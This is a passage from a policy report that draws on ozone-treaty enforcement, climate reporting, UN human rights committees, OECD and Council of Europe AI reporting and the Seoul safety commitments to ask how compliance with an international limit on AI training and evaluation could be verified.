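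Scientists can estimate total emissions of CFC-11 from how fast its concentration in the atmosphere falls. The gas lasts an average of about 57.5 years there, so without new emissions its concentration would fall by roughly 1.7% a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by only 0.85% a year, because old foam was still leaking. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline then slowed to 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They estimated that yearly emissions in 2014–2016 were 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes higher than in 2002–2012, an increase of about 25%.

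The measurements also suggested where the gas came from. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. After 2012, autumn air samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii that contained more CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Wind records linked these polluted samples to eastern Asia.

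Montzka and colleagues tested other explanations. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but in their simulations such changes alone did not widen the difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the hemispheres. Old foam was an unlikely source because the share of the remaining stock that leaks each year would have had to double in 15 years. If demolished buildings were the source, emissions should also have risen first in rich countries, where companies had used most of the CFC-11, but American emissions were falling. The most plausible explanation was new production that no country had reported.

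That evidence identified a region but not a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, looked for those responsible by buying and testing chemicals from Chinese suppliers. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that EIA found CFC-11 in mixtures sold for making foam. EIA suspected that new Chinese building standards, combined with the phase-out of an HCFC used in foam, had made the legal chemicals more expensive. If so, the treaty's HCFC phase-out had helped make it more profitable to violate its ban on CFC-11.

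The following year, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the increase to eastern China. They combined measurements from stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island, which often receive air from China, with models of the wind to work out where the gas had come from. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody could trace the rest with confidence, partly because large parts of the world had no station close enough to measure regional emissions.

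### What happened after the discovery

At a meeting of the parties in July 2018, China's delegation called EIA's accusations against 18 companies baseless and complained about how the group had gathered evidence, but it praised the scientific work of Montzka and colleagues. By November, according to Yang, China acknowledged that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". A government can more easily dismiss an undercover investigation than peer-reviewed measurements that scientists in several countries can check.

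China also inspected its own companies. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which reproduces the government's account, describes three secret CFC-11 plants that officials closed in 2018 and 2019. One was behind a seafood workshop, and the other two were in unused buildings at ordinary companies. Inspectors visited 1,172 companies in 2018 and another 656 in 2019. After the first campaign, six companies paid fines totalling 1.4 million yuan. The government also stationed officials at all 16 factories that produced CFC-11's main raw material as a by-product.

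The officials found about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11, less than 1% of the extra amount eastern China had been emitting each year. Illegal producers would have sold most of their output, so a small stock does not prove these plants were small. But the raids did not account for the thousands of tonnes scientists had measured, and three years after the discovery EIA (2021) still considered the exact scale unknown.

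By 2019, eastern China's CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year from their 2014–2017 level, returning to the level before the rise. Emissions of two related chemicals had dropped one or two years earlier, which suggests that illegal production began to decline in 2017 or 2018. Some of the fall may therefore have started before the inspections. Foam in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, and it will leak slowly for decades.

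The treaty's formal procedure played a small part in this. China's reported production was within its limit, and the parties never formally ruled that China had violated the treaty. They debated the evidence in public, asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, and urged every country to enforce the ban. Under a draft decision, the secretariat would also consider how to respond to illegal production, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. In 2019 the secretariat wrote a paper on how to handle illegal production, including possible gaps in the non-compliance procedure, according to EIA (2025).

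The fund gave the other countries more leverage. China had received more money from it than any other country, and Japan warned that it might be difficult to keep contributing at the same level if recipients were still producing CFC-11. UNEP recorded that the fund's governing committee then reviewed how China monitored companies and enforced the ban. The Chinese government acted without outside inspectors needing to enter its factories, though it helped that the violators seem to have been small private firms rather than a state programme.

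More than five years passed between the rise in emissions and the 2018 paper, and tracing the main source took another year. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades, and the extra emissions probably did not set that recovery back substantially. If detection took as long for AI, a forbidden training run lasting 29 days would be over years before anyone reported it.

The parties have since put money into better measurements. In 2026 the fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and $1.8 million to keep three planned stations running. These sums are very small compared with the cost of a large data centre. NRDC, an American environmental group, describes another gap between what countries report and what scientists measure, this one for HFC-23, an extremely powerful greenhouse gas.

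### Climate reports without a common limit

The ozone treaty sets limits that a country can breach. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, by contrast, each country chooses its own climate target and has no legal duty to meet it. The duty to report is firmer. Countries must submit a biennial transparency report with an inventory of their greenhouse gas emissions and an account of progress towards their target. Richer countries also report the financial help they have given. The least developed countries and small island states may decide when to report.

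The first climate reports under the Paris Agreement were due by 31 December 2024. Slightly under half of the roughly 195 parties met the deadline, and more than 100 had reported a year later. The ozone treaty's rate is much higher, at 86%, but its reports cover a limited list of chemicals, while a climate report covers a whole economy. The second round of climate reports is due by 31 December 2026, so a low count for that round before then would not mean that countries were failing to report. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and no longer owes reports under it.

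Experts nominated by governments review the reports. They check whether a country followed the reporting rules and suggest improvements, but they may not judge whether its target or policies are good enough. Other governments can then question the country in a public session. Most of an inventory comes from simple multiplication:

emissions = activity × emissions per unit of activity.

For coal, the activity is the number of tonnes burned. A reviewer can easily spot an unusual figure for the carbon dioxide emitted per tonne, but the number of tonnes comes from national statistics. In 2015, after a new economic census, China raised its official coal consumption for 2012 by about 17% to correct an error that its own statisticians, not a climate reviewer, had found.

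The agreement's 12-member compliance committee has few powers and describes its approach as "non-punitive". It can open a case when a country fails to submit a target or a required report, but not when the country misses its target. It can discuss serious and persistent flaws in a report only if the country agrees. The committee can talk with the country, help it find money, suggest an action plan, and state publicly that the country has not met an obligation. In 2025, when most parties were late with their new targets, the committee sent reminder letters and allowed extra time to reply, according to EnviroNews Nigeria.

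Independent measurement is also harder for carbon dioxide than for CFC-11, because forests, soils and oceans absorb and release huge amounts of it. Satellites are better at finding large methane leaks. But the UN Environment Programme said in 2024 that it had sent governments and companies more than 1,200 warnings about such leaks over two years and had received substantive replies to only about 1%. So a reliable measurement does not guarantee a response. China had reason to respond in the CFC-11 case, because the chemical was already illegal almost everywhere and the country had reputation and money to lose.

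### What could serve as the atmospheric station for compute

CFC-11 is unusually easy to monitor. It has no significant natural source, it spreads around the world, and a factory owner cannot remove it from the air before scientists measure it. A training run leaves no such trace outside the data centre, but it needs chips, a building and electricity, all of which outsiders can observe to some extent.

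Chip sales records could reveal that a country has more chips than it declared, but even a small error would matter. If the records missed 1% of the H100s that Nvidia shipped in 2024, 15,000 to 20,000 chips would go unrecorded, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about five or six months. Smugglers and shell companies would make the error larger. A country that makes its own chips could falsify the sales records as well as the declaration. In that case, a verifier could look further up the supply chain, at imports of chipmaking machines or memory, much as China placed officials at the factories that made CFC-11's raw material.

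Satellite images work best for finding large new buildings, because construction takes months and the cooling equipment and power lines are hard to hide. They show much less about a computing cluster inside an old factory, which is the sort of place where the secret CFC-11 plants were.

Electricity use makes a large data center easier to find than a small one. Suppose each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, which is about twice the rated power of an H100 alone. A site with 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts and need a major grid connection or its own power station. A site with 5,000 chips would draw 7 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do, and one with 1,000 chips would draw only 1.4 megawatts. A developer who split a training run between twenty sites, as Scher and Thiergart expect a cheater to do, would therefore be much harder to find.

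Outsiders have already used heat to check what a company was doing. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, published thermal images from a flight over xAI's data centre in Memphis. They showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, though the company had applied for permission to run only 15. The group didn't need access to the site, but it already knew where to look and could legally fly over the building. A foreign verifier would probably have to use satellites, and a government could refuse to share its electricity records.

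These methods are better at finding undeclared capacity than undeclared use. A data centre that draws 140 megawatts could be used to train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or mine cryptocurrency. Telling these apart would take the workload checks described earlier, which need instruments at the site. Outside measurements would mostly give a verifier reasons to ask for an inspection, just as the atmospheric measurements gave investigators a region to search for factories.

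An AI agreement could improve on the ozone treaty by setting out in advance what happens when independent measurements conflict with a country's report. For example, if sales records and satellite images suggested that a country had 20,000 undeclared chips, the verifier could demand an explanation within days and then visit the suspected site, even if the country's declaration was formally in order. Publishing the measurements would also help countries without spy satellites, because any government could read them, as with the CFC-11 studies.

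None of this would show whether a developer had properly evaluated a model. A careful developer and a careless one could buy the same chips, use the same building and pay similar electricity bills, because safety tests need little computing power compared with training. The careless developer might even use more electricity if it ran thousands of easy tests. The closest equivalent to an air sample is for outsiders to test the released model and compare their results with the developer's claims. But such tests come after release, and they cannot show what the developer tested beforehand or whether the results changed its plans. A verifier would still need access inside the company to find that out.

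## Periodic reports to the UN human rights treaty bodies

Under the UN's human rights treaties, each state reports on its own conduct. No instrument can detect torture or discrimination from a distance, as air sampling can detect CFC-11, so most of the independent evidence comes from victims, lawyers and campaign groups. Committees of experts, called treaty bodies, compare the state's report with this evidence. Each of the ten committees is responsible for a treaty or protocol on a subject such as torture, racial discrimination or children's rights. The states that have joined a treaty elect its committee. The members serve part-time without a salary and should not take instructions from their governments.

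Every UN member has joined at least one UN human rights treaty, and several of the committees that monitor these treaties already comment on AI. A government that wanted an existing UN body to receive AI reports might well suggest this system.

### One reporting cycle

A state that joins the 1984 Convention against Torture must submit its first report within a year and another every four years. The report describes the country's laws, prosecutions, police training and prisons. The ten-member Committee against Torture reads it and sends back questions, called a list of issues, about gaps and anything that conflicts with other information. The state answers in writing.

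Campaign groups, bar associations and national human rights commissions send the committee their own evidence, often called shadow reports. These can include medical records or interviews with prisoners that the government left out. The committee therefore doesn't have to rely only on what the state reports, whereas the unit that collects reports on biological weapons largely does. But shadow reports are most detailed where activists can work safely, and the worst abuses often happen elsewhere.

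The dialogue takes place in Geneva, usually over two half-days, and anyone can watch it online. Committee members question a delegation of officials from the state. The committee then publishes its concluding observations, which set out progress, concerns and recommendations. It picks a few urgent recommendations and asks the state to report on them within a year. The state's next full report should account for the rest.

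### What the committees can do

A state that joins a treaty has a legal duty to report and to respect the rights in it. But the committee's conclusions do not bind the state as a court's judgment would. They carry weight as an expert reading of the treaty, and national judges sometimes rely on them. A government that disagrees can ignore them, and no committee can fine it or suspend its treaty rights.

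Most committees also hear complaints from individuals, if the state has agreed. They registered 408 new complaints in 2023, and at their current pace they would need more than six years to decide those already waiting. Six committees can open an inquiry into grave or systematic violations, but they normally need the state's consent to visit. In 2022 and 2023, the committees that can conduct inquiries or visits made only four visits in total.

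Unlike the other treaty bodies, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture mainly carries out inspections. Countries that join a separate protocol agree in advance to let it into any place where they detain people. Even so, it suspended a visit to Australia in 2022 because two state governments refused it entry to some facilities, and it later cancelled the rest of the visit. Australia's national government had accepted the protocol without first making sure that the state governments would comply. An AI treaty could face the same problem if a government promised access to privately owned data centres without passing a law that required the owners to admit inspectors.

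### Overdue reports and long queues

The UN Secretary-General reports on the treaty body system every two years. According to the United Nations' *Status of the human rights treaty body system* (2024), 54 of 197 states (27%) had no overdue reports at the end of 2023, up from 15% two years earlier. The other 143 states owed 483 reports, 208 of them first reports. In 2020, Geneva Academy's *Treaty Bodies, States and NGOs Discuss the Last Report* put the share of states that were up to date below 20%.

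The 27% figure makes the system look worse than it is, because a state that has joined eight treaties counts as non-compliant if it is late with one report. States had accepted about 1,750 reporting duties, counting each treaty and two protocols on children separately. If each overdue report matches one duty, about 28% were overdue. That is still roughly twice the share of parties that missed the ozone treaty's latest deadline. The committees' chairs have complained of reports more than 25 years late, according to the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a campaign group in Geneva.

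States that do report have to wait. At the end of 2023 the committees had 373 reports to review and were completing about 136 reviews a year, so the queue would have taken 2.7 years to clear. By January 2026 the queue had shrunk to 332 reports, according to ISHR's *UN financial crisis*, but the committees expected to finish only about 86 reviews that year. At that rate, clearing the queue would take 3.9 years. More than 30 states had yet to receive a first review from the committee on disability rights.

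Long waits also discourage reporting. At the chairs' meeting in June 2026, a UN official accepted that a state has little reason to submit a report that nobody will review for four or five years (United Nations, *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies*, 2026, automatic transcript). By then, the state has to update much of what it wrote.

### What the cash shortage did

The committees depend almost entirely on the UN's regular budget, so their work is disrupted when member states pay late. UN officials told the committees' chairs that 40% of meetings had been cancelled in 2025 and 43% in 2026. ISHR's compilation, citing the UN's human rights chief, gives a cut of 30% for 2025, so the exact figure is uncertain. State reviews fell by about 30% in 2025, according to ISHR's *HRC63* (2026).

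For the first time, the Committee against Torture had to cancel a session for lack of cash, which postponed six country reviews and the consideration of 30 complaints. In July 2025, the Human Rights Committee, which covers civil and political rights, asked states to help it hold its third session of the year and to allow voluntary contributions (UN Geneva, 2025), but the session was not held. The torture subcommittee normally makes eight or nine visits a year but made four in 2025.

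Staff shortages were already limiting the committees' work. The General Assembly approved additional posts for 2024, but because of a hiring freeze, the UN had filled none of them by the time of the Secretary-General's report that year.

In April 2026 the United States owed $2.04 billion of the $2.80 billion in unpaid regular UN dues, and China owed $429 million, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026). Both made large payments in September, and China paid its dues for the year in full. The committees' lost sessions are good evidence that late payment can disable a monitoring body. This strengthens the case for funding an AI verifier through the levy on chips or data centres mentioned earlier.

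### Two reforms that stalled

The committees have tried to make reporting easier. Under the simplified procedure, a committee sends its questions first, and the state's answers serve as its report. The Committee against Torture introduced this procedure, and its representative told the June 2026 meeting that the procedure had made the dialogue more focused and practical.

Across the system, however, the procedure has not produced more reports. The number submitted has dropped sharply since 2019, and UN officials told the chairs that the procedure had arguably failed to increase reporting. The pandemic and the growing queue may explain part of the drop. The procedure also creates work for the committees, which have to research each country before the country has written anything. The committee on economic and social rights stopped offering it for lack of resources. The committee on racial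 discrimination offers it only to states with long-overdue reports, which annoys states that report on time.

The chairs also want a fixed calendar, under which each committee would review every state once every eight years and check its progress halfway through. States would know the date long in advance, and the committees would still question those that never report. In his 2024 report, the Secretary-General estimated that the calendar would require 122.7 weeks of meetings a year, compared with 90.75 under the existing formula for 2026 and 2027. If the committees lose 43% of those 90.75 weeks, they will have about 52.

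UN officials told the chairs that, with so little time, some committees would need between 18 and 22 years to review every state once. The committees can also review a state that has not submitted a report, but they have been reluctant to do so and did it only once in 2024 and 2025.

### When states review each other

Governments also question each other about human rights at the UN. In the Universal Periodic Review, the Human Rights Council examines each of the 193 UN members every four or five years. The review covers all human rights subjects, even where a state has not joined the relevant treaty (UPR Info, 2026). The reviewers work from three documents: the state's report, a summary of UN findings that includes the treaty bodies' conclusions, and a summary of submissions from campaign groups.

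Participation in the Universal Periodic Review has been far better than in the treaty bodies. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, puts the reporting rate at 100% since 2008 and says that states had accepted 76% of the recommendations in the current round by November 2025. The fixed date probably helps, because other governments can see when one is absent. The review is also easier on governments because it lasts only a few hours, friendly states often use their time to offer praise, and the state under review chooses which recommendations to accept.

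In November 2025, the United States became the first country to miss its turn in the UN human rights review and not return within the same round of scheduling. Israel stayed away in 2013 but took part nine months later, according to The Independent's *US skips human rights review by UN body*. The council gave the United States another date, 10 November 2026, and it stayed away again. Outlook India's *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment Delayed* (2026) quotes the State Department as giving "no credibility to the agency".

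Under the council's rules, a review cannot go ahead without the country concerned, so the council postponed the US review to January 2027. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) argues that this encourages other governments to treat the review as optional. An AI agreement should let its reviewers proceed with whatever evidence they have when a state does not attend.

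### Does reporting change what states do?

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over almost 40 years, on subjects including torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that had joined a treaty did not reliably behave better than similar countries that had not, and sometimes they behaved worse. She suggested that governments earn praise for joining, which may relieve the pressure on them to improve, while weak monitoring lets them carry on as before.

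Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks replied in 2003 that her data could not support such a pessimistic conclusion. States choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members may already differ in ways that a statistical model misses. Torture is also hidden, so a country that allows more scrutiny can look worse because outsiders discover more of it. Christopher Fariss (2014) found that human rights monitors had become stricter over the decades. After he adjusted for this, membership of the torture convention was associated with better conduct.

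In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons combined studies of individual countries with statistical methods meant to separate a treaty's effect from a government's reasons for joining. She found that treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships. People there had abuses to complain about and some freedom to organise, and they could use the treaty in parliament, in court and in public campaigns. People in dictatorships had little chance to use it, and people in stable democracies often had other protections.

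These studies mostly concern joining a treaty, but Cosette Creamer and Simmons looked at reporting itself in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019). Using data on states' reports to the Committee against Torture, they found that participation in the process was associated with less widespread torture. They also found that reviews prompted shadow reports, press coverage and debate in national parliaments, which suggests how the process might have an effect.

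Selection is a problem here too, because a government that already plans to reform its police may be more willing to report. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but they cannot randomly assign countries to report. Yonatan Lupu (2013) tried to account for selection by estimating states' willingness to make such commitments from the treaties they had joined. He found improvements from the convention on women's rights but no clear effect from the torture convention. Reporting probably does some good where local people can use it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

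If Creamer and Simmons are right about how reporting works, reporting would do much less to uphold a limit on AI training than it does for human rights. A family whose son dies in police custody knows that something has happened and has a reason to campaign. A secret training run has no obvious victims, and the people who know about it may have signed confidentiality agreements.

### What the committees have said about AI

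The committees publish general comments, which explain how they interpret their treaties. Several already cover AI:

- In 2018 the Human Rights Committee wrote that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless it was established that their use would respect the right to life.
- In 2020 the committee on economic and social rights called for laws that make companies guard against discrimination by AI systems.
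- The same year, the committee on racial discrimination warned that police algorithms can repeat the bias in their data, and asked for independent oversight.
- In 2021 the committee on children's rights asked states to make companies assess how their digital products, including automated systems, affect children.

Like concluding observations, these comments are not binding, but they give committees a basis for asking about AI in any country's next review without a new treaty. The comments cover how people use AI and whom it harms, but not how many chips states have or how developers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

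### Checking compute and evaluations

If governments asked one of these committees to check that training runs stayed under a ceiling of 10^26 operations, the work would fall to part-time experts chosen for their knowledge of human rights. They would have a small staff, since the UN allows about six weeks of one official's time for each state review. They could read a declaration and ask sensible questions about it, but they could not confirm a chip count or re-run part of a training job.

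A four-year reporting cycle would be even less suitable for an AI agreement. A cluster of 100,000 chips can complete a forbidden training run in 29 days, so it could complete about 50 between reports. Annual reports would help, but the committees already cannot keep up with the reports they receive.

Public sessions help victims and journalists, but a state would not use them to disclose the locations of its data centres or the weaknesses of a model. The committee could hold private sessions for such matters, though campaign groups would then lose much of their role. The committees also deal with governments and have no right to enter a company's premises or demand its records. The torture subcommittee's right of entry applies only to places of detention.

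Evaluations are slightly more promising. A committee could ask whether a country's law requires tests before release, who carries them out and what happens when a model fails. It could compare the answers with evidence from former employees. This would help identify countries with no rules at all, but it would not show whether the tests were any good.

Membership is also an obstacle, because the United States and China have only two of the nine main treaties in common, those on torture and racial discrimination. The United States has not joined the main treaties on economic and social rights, women, children or disability, and China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights. Neither country accepts individual complaints to any of the committees. Even if states added an AI protocol with inspection powers to one of these treaties, its committee would contribute little beyond its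 name and procedures.

### The case for using them

The treaty bodies are much better suited to AI systems that violate people's rights. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and for several years they used a risk-scoring algorithm that took nationality into account. Many families fell into serious debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The evidence came from parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament, and finding it did not require inspecting chips. The same kinds of people write or use shadow reports.

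In a case like this, the features that make the committees poor inspectors of data centres become advantages. Public sessions let victims hear officials explain themselves. Experts in discrimination law can judge whether a system treats people unfairly, even if they could not build one. A slow cycle still harms the people affected, but a benefits system may run for years, so even a late recommendation can change it. The committees can also compare how different countries handle the same problem, and could share their findings with newer bodies, such as the one that reviews reports under the Council of Europe's AI convention.

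The committees might be able to address catastrophic risk through the right to life. In its 2018 comment, the Human Rights Committee said that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. The committee could therefore ask a government what it does to stop a developer from releasing a model that would help terrorists make a pathogen. It could ask this of the United States, which is a party to the treaty and has many of the leading developers, but China is not a party and would not have to answer.

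States could start without amending any treaty. The committees could add standard questions on AI to their lists of issues, and the UN's human rights office could hire a few technical advisers to help the committees judge the answers. This would cost far less than an inspectorate, but the committees would first need enough money to hold their ordinary meetings.

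## Existing bodies that already collect reports on AI commitments

Unlike the human rights committees, which would have to add AI to their existing work, some international organisations already collect reports on AI. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes companies' accounts of how they manage AI risks. The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union, has an AI treaty under which governments will report to each other. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, helps governments assess how ready they are for AI. Most of this work is recent, so an organisation with a thin record may just have had little time. But in some cases governments deliberately left out the powers a verifier would need.

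### The OECD's questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks and reporting on them publicly. In March 2024 G7 ministers promised to find a way to monitor whether companies applied the code. The OECD wrote a questionnaire for this purpose and opened it in February 2025.

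*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 questions on seven subjects, including how a company assesses risks, protects its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. None of the subjects covers how many chips a company has or how large its training runs are. An organisation can file a report only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese companies such as DeepSeek cannot file.

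The OECD lists 25 reports for 2025 and another 35 for 2026, up to 30 November. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and apparently Google filed in both years. Amazon filed only in 2025 and the Canadian developer Cohere only in 2026. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have never filed.

The number of organisations that filed rose from 25 in 2025 to 35 in 2026, but only about 16 of those that filed in 2025 did so again. Ten of the 19 newcomers were French, probably because France held the G7 presidency that year. When the OECD (2026) launched a new version of the questionnaire in Paris in May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. Roughly 20 of them had filed by the end of November, but Amazon and Mistral had not.

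Nobody can calculate a participation rate from these numbers, because there is no list of organisations that ought to report. The ozone treaty's secretariat knows which 198 parties must send it figures, whereas the OECD publishes reports from whoever volunteers. In both years, the volunteers included Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Bogen and colleagues list the school's first report at 14 pages and Anthropic's at 10.

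The OECD's staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. But they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Under the pilot's rules, the OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for giving false information or acting against what it reported, but someone else would have to discover the problem first. The OECD may also remove organisations that have not reported for more than a year. Nine of the 2025 filers had passed that limit by the end of November 2026.

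### What companies wrote

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers too general to verify. Companies often did not distinguish between safeguards they already used and ones they were planning or trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates. Many questions led to vague answers because they asked only whether a company did something, not how.

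The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about particular models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can later change or delete. Bogen and colleagues noticed that some leading developers gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to documents they had already published, even though these developers had the staff to answer in detail and faced the most public scrutiny.

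The exercise still has some value. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the first 20 reports, notes that several participants found the work useful internally because legal, technical and management staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. Developers of highly capable models also reported setting thresholds at which they would add safeguards. Employees and journalists can compare such statements with a company's later behaviour.

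Companies have resisted attempts to turn the reports into an assessment. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, researchers presented a draft system for scoring the answers, and several participants strongly objected. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an article based partly on interviews with 11 of the first 19 filers, explains that rankings could discourage companies from taking part and reward them for looking good instead of being open. The worry is reasonable for a voluntary system, because a company that admits a weakness could score worse than one that hides it. But a verifier has to be able to reach conclusions that the inspected party dislikes, as money-laundering reviewers can when they grade countries and publish the results.

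Version 2.0 of the questionnaire fixes some of the practical problems. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI, and it covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026. The more specific questions should make the answers easier to compare, but the OECD still does not check whether they are true. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies should at least disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who the auditor was and what the audit found.

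### A treaty waiting for ratifications

Unlike the OECD's questionnaire, the Council of Europe's AI convention creates legal duties. It commits governments, which began signing it in September 2024, to make sure AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must have independent oversight at home and report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference, made up of the parties' governments, can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes but cannot impose penalties.

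Nobody has reported yet because the convention is not in force. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the treaty register in the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December, the treaty's waiting period would have delayed its start until April 2027, and the first reports might not have been due until 2029.

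Ratification often takes years, and the EU needed 20 months. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points to the parliamentary votes and legal reviews governments must complete first. It also suggests that governments may delay because signing already lets them present themselves as supporters of human rights in AI, whereas ratifying would help to start a conference that might gradually raise expectations of its members. The chemical weapons treaty took more than four years to enter into force, but it needed 65 ratifications. The AI convention needs only five and had one after two years.

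The exemptions in the Council of Europe (2024) convention would matter more to a verifier than the delay. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A large training run takes place before a model is available, so a government could comply with the convention and report nothing about the runs that a compute agreement would limit.

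The convention's rules are weaker for private companies than for public authorities. Parties "shall apply" the convention to public authorities, but need only "address risks and impacts" from private companies in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each government chooses how to do this. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main duties to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. Accurate reports to the conference could therefore describe quite different obligations.

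### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO has by far the widest membership of the three organisations. Its members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, and UNESCO's constitution obliges them to report on what they have done about its recommendations. UNESCO says that the AI recommendation, unlike other international instruments, includes chapters on monitoring and evaluation. But it isn't a treaty, and a government that ignores it breaks no binding rule on AI.

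The main practical tool is UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, economy, education and technical infrastructure. By 2025 UNESCO had worked on assessments with nearly 60 countries, or about 31% of its 194 members, according to the International Telecommunication Union's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Most were in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. The assessments are voluntary and mainly help governments plan, so the lack of one doesn't show that a country failed to comply.

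Governments also help to write their own assessments. In February 2026, India launched one that UNESCO had produced with the country's electronics ministry and the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme (CADE, *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). This makes sense for planning, since officials are more likely to act on advice they helped to prepare, but it would not be acceptable for checking a limit on training, because the inspected government would be helping to judge its own compliance.

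UNESCO would be better suited to keeping a register of national AI laws. Its assessments already identify countries with no relevant law or regulator, much as the Security Council's committee on resolution 1540 does for weapons. But the United States, which has the most frontier developers, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

### The Seoul promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the existing commitments closest to a future evaluation agreement, have no official monitor. Sixteen AI companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework had to state the level at which the company would consider a risk intolerable and the steps it would take to stay below that level.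 If those steps could not keep a risk below that level, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

Companies also promised to be open with outsiders, including governments, about how they carried out these commitments, but no government or international body was given the job of checking. The British government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, keeps the list of signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It last updated the list three days before the Paris summit opened, to add new names.

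METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks which signatories of the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 12 of the 20 had done so. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also from METR, still listed the same 12 in December 2025, ten months after the deadline for publishing one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. The other eight signatories were Mistral, IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Meta and xAI have published frameworks but have never answered the OECD's questionnaire.

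A promise to publish a document is easy to check because anyone can see whether the document exists. But simply counting published documents can make a company look better than it should. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, and published it that August.

It is harder to tell whether the frameworks contain what the companies promised. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best existing practice from all 12 would have scored 52%. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not by itself mean that a company broke its promise. But two of the most common gaps concern the core of the pledge.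 Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specify which abilities would make them pause development.

A vague threshold is hard for anyone to enforce. Suppose a company promises to stop if a model gives "significant" help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests then show that the model makes novices somewhat more successful. The company can decide that the help is not significant and continue without breaking its promise. An international agreement would need to define the test and the result that triggers a pause, and name someone other than the developer to make the decision.

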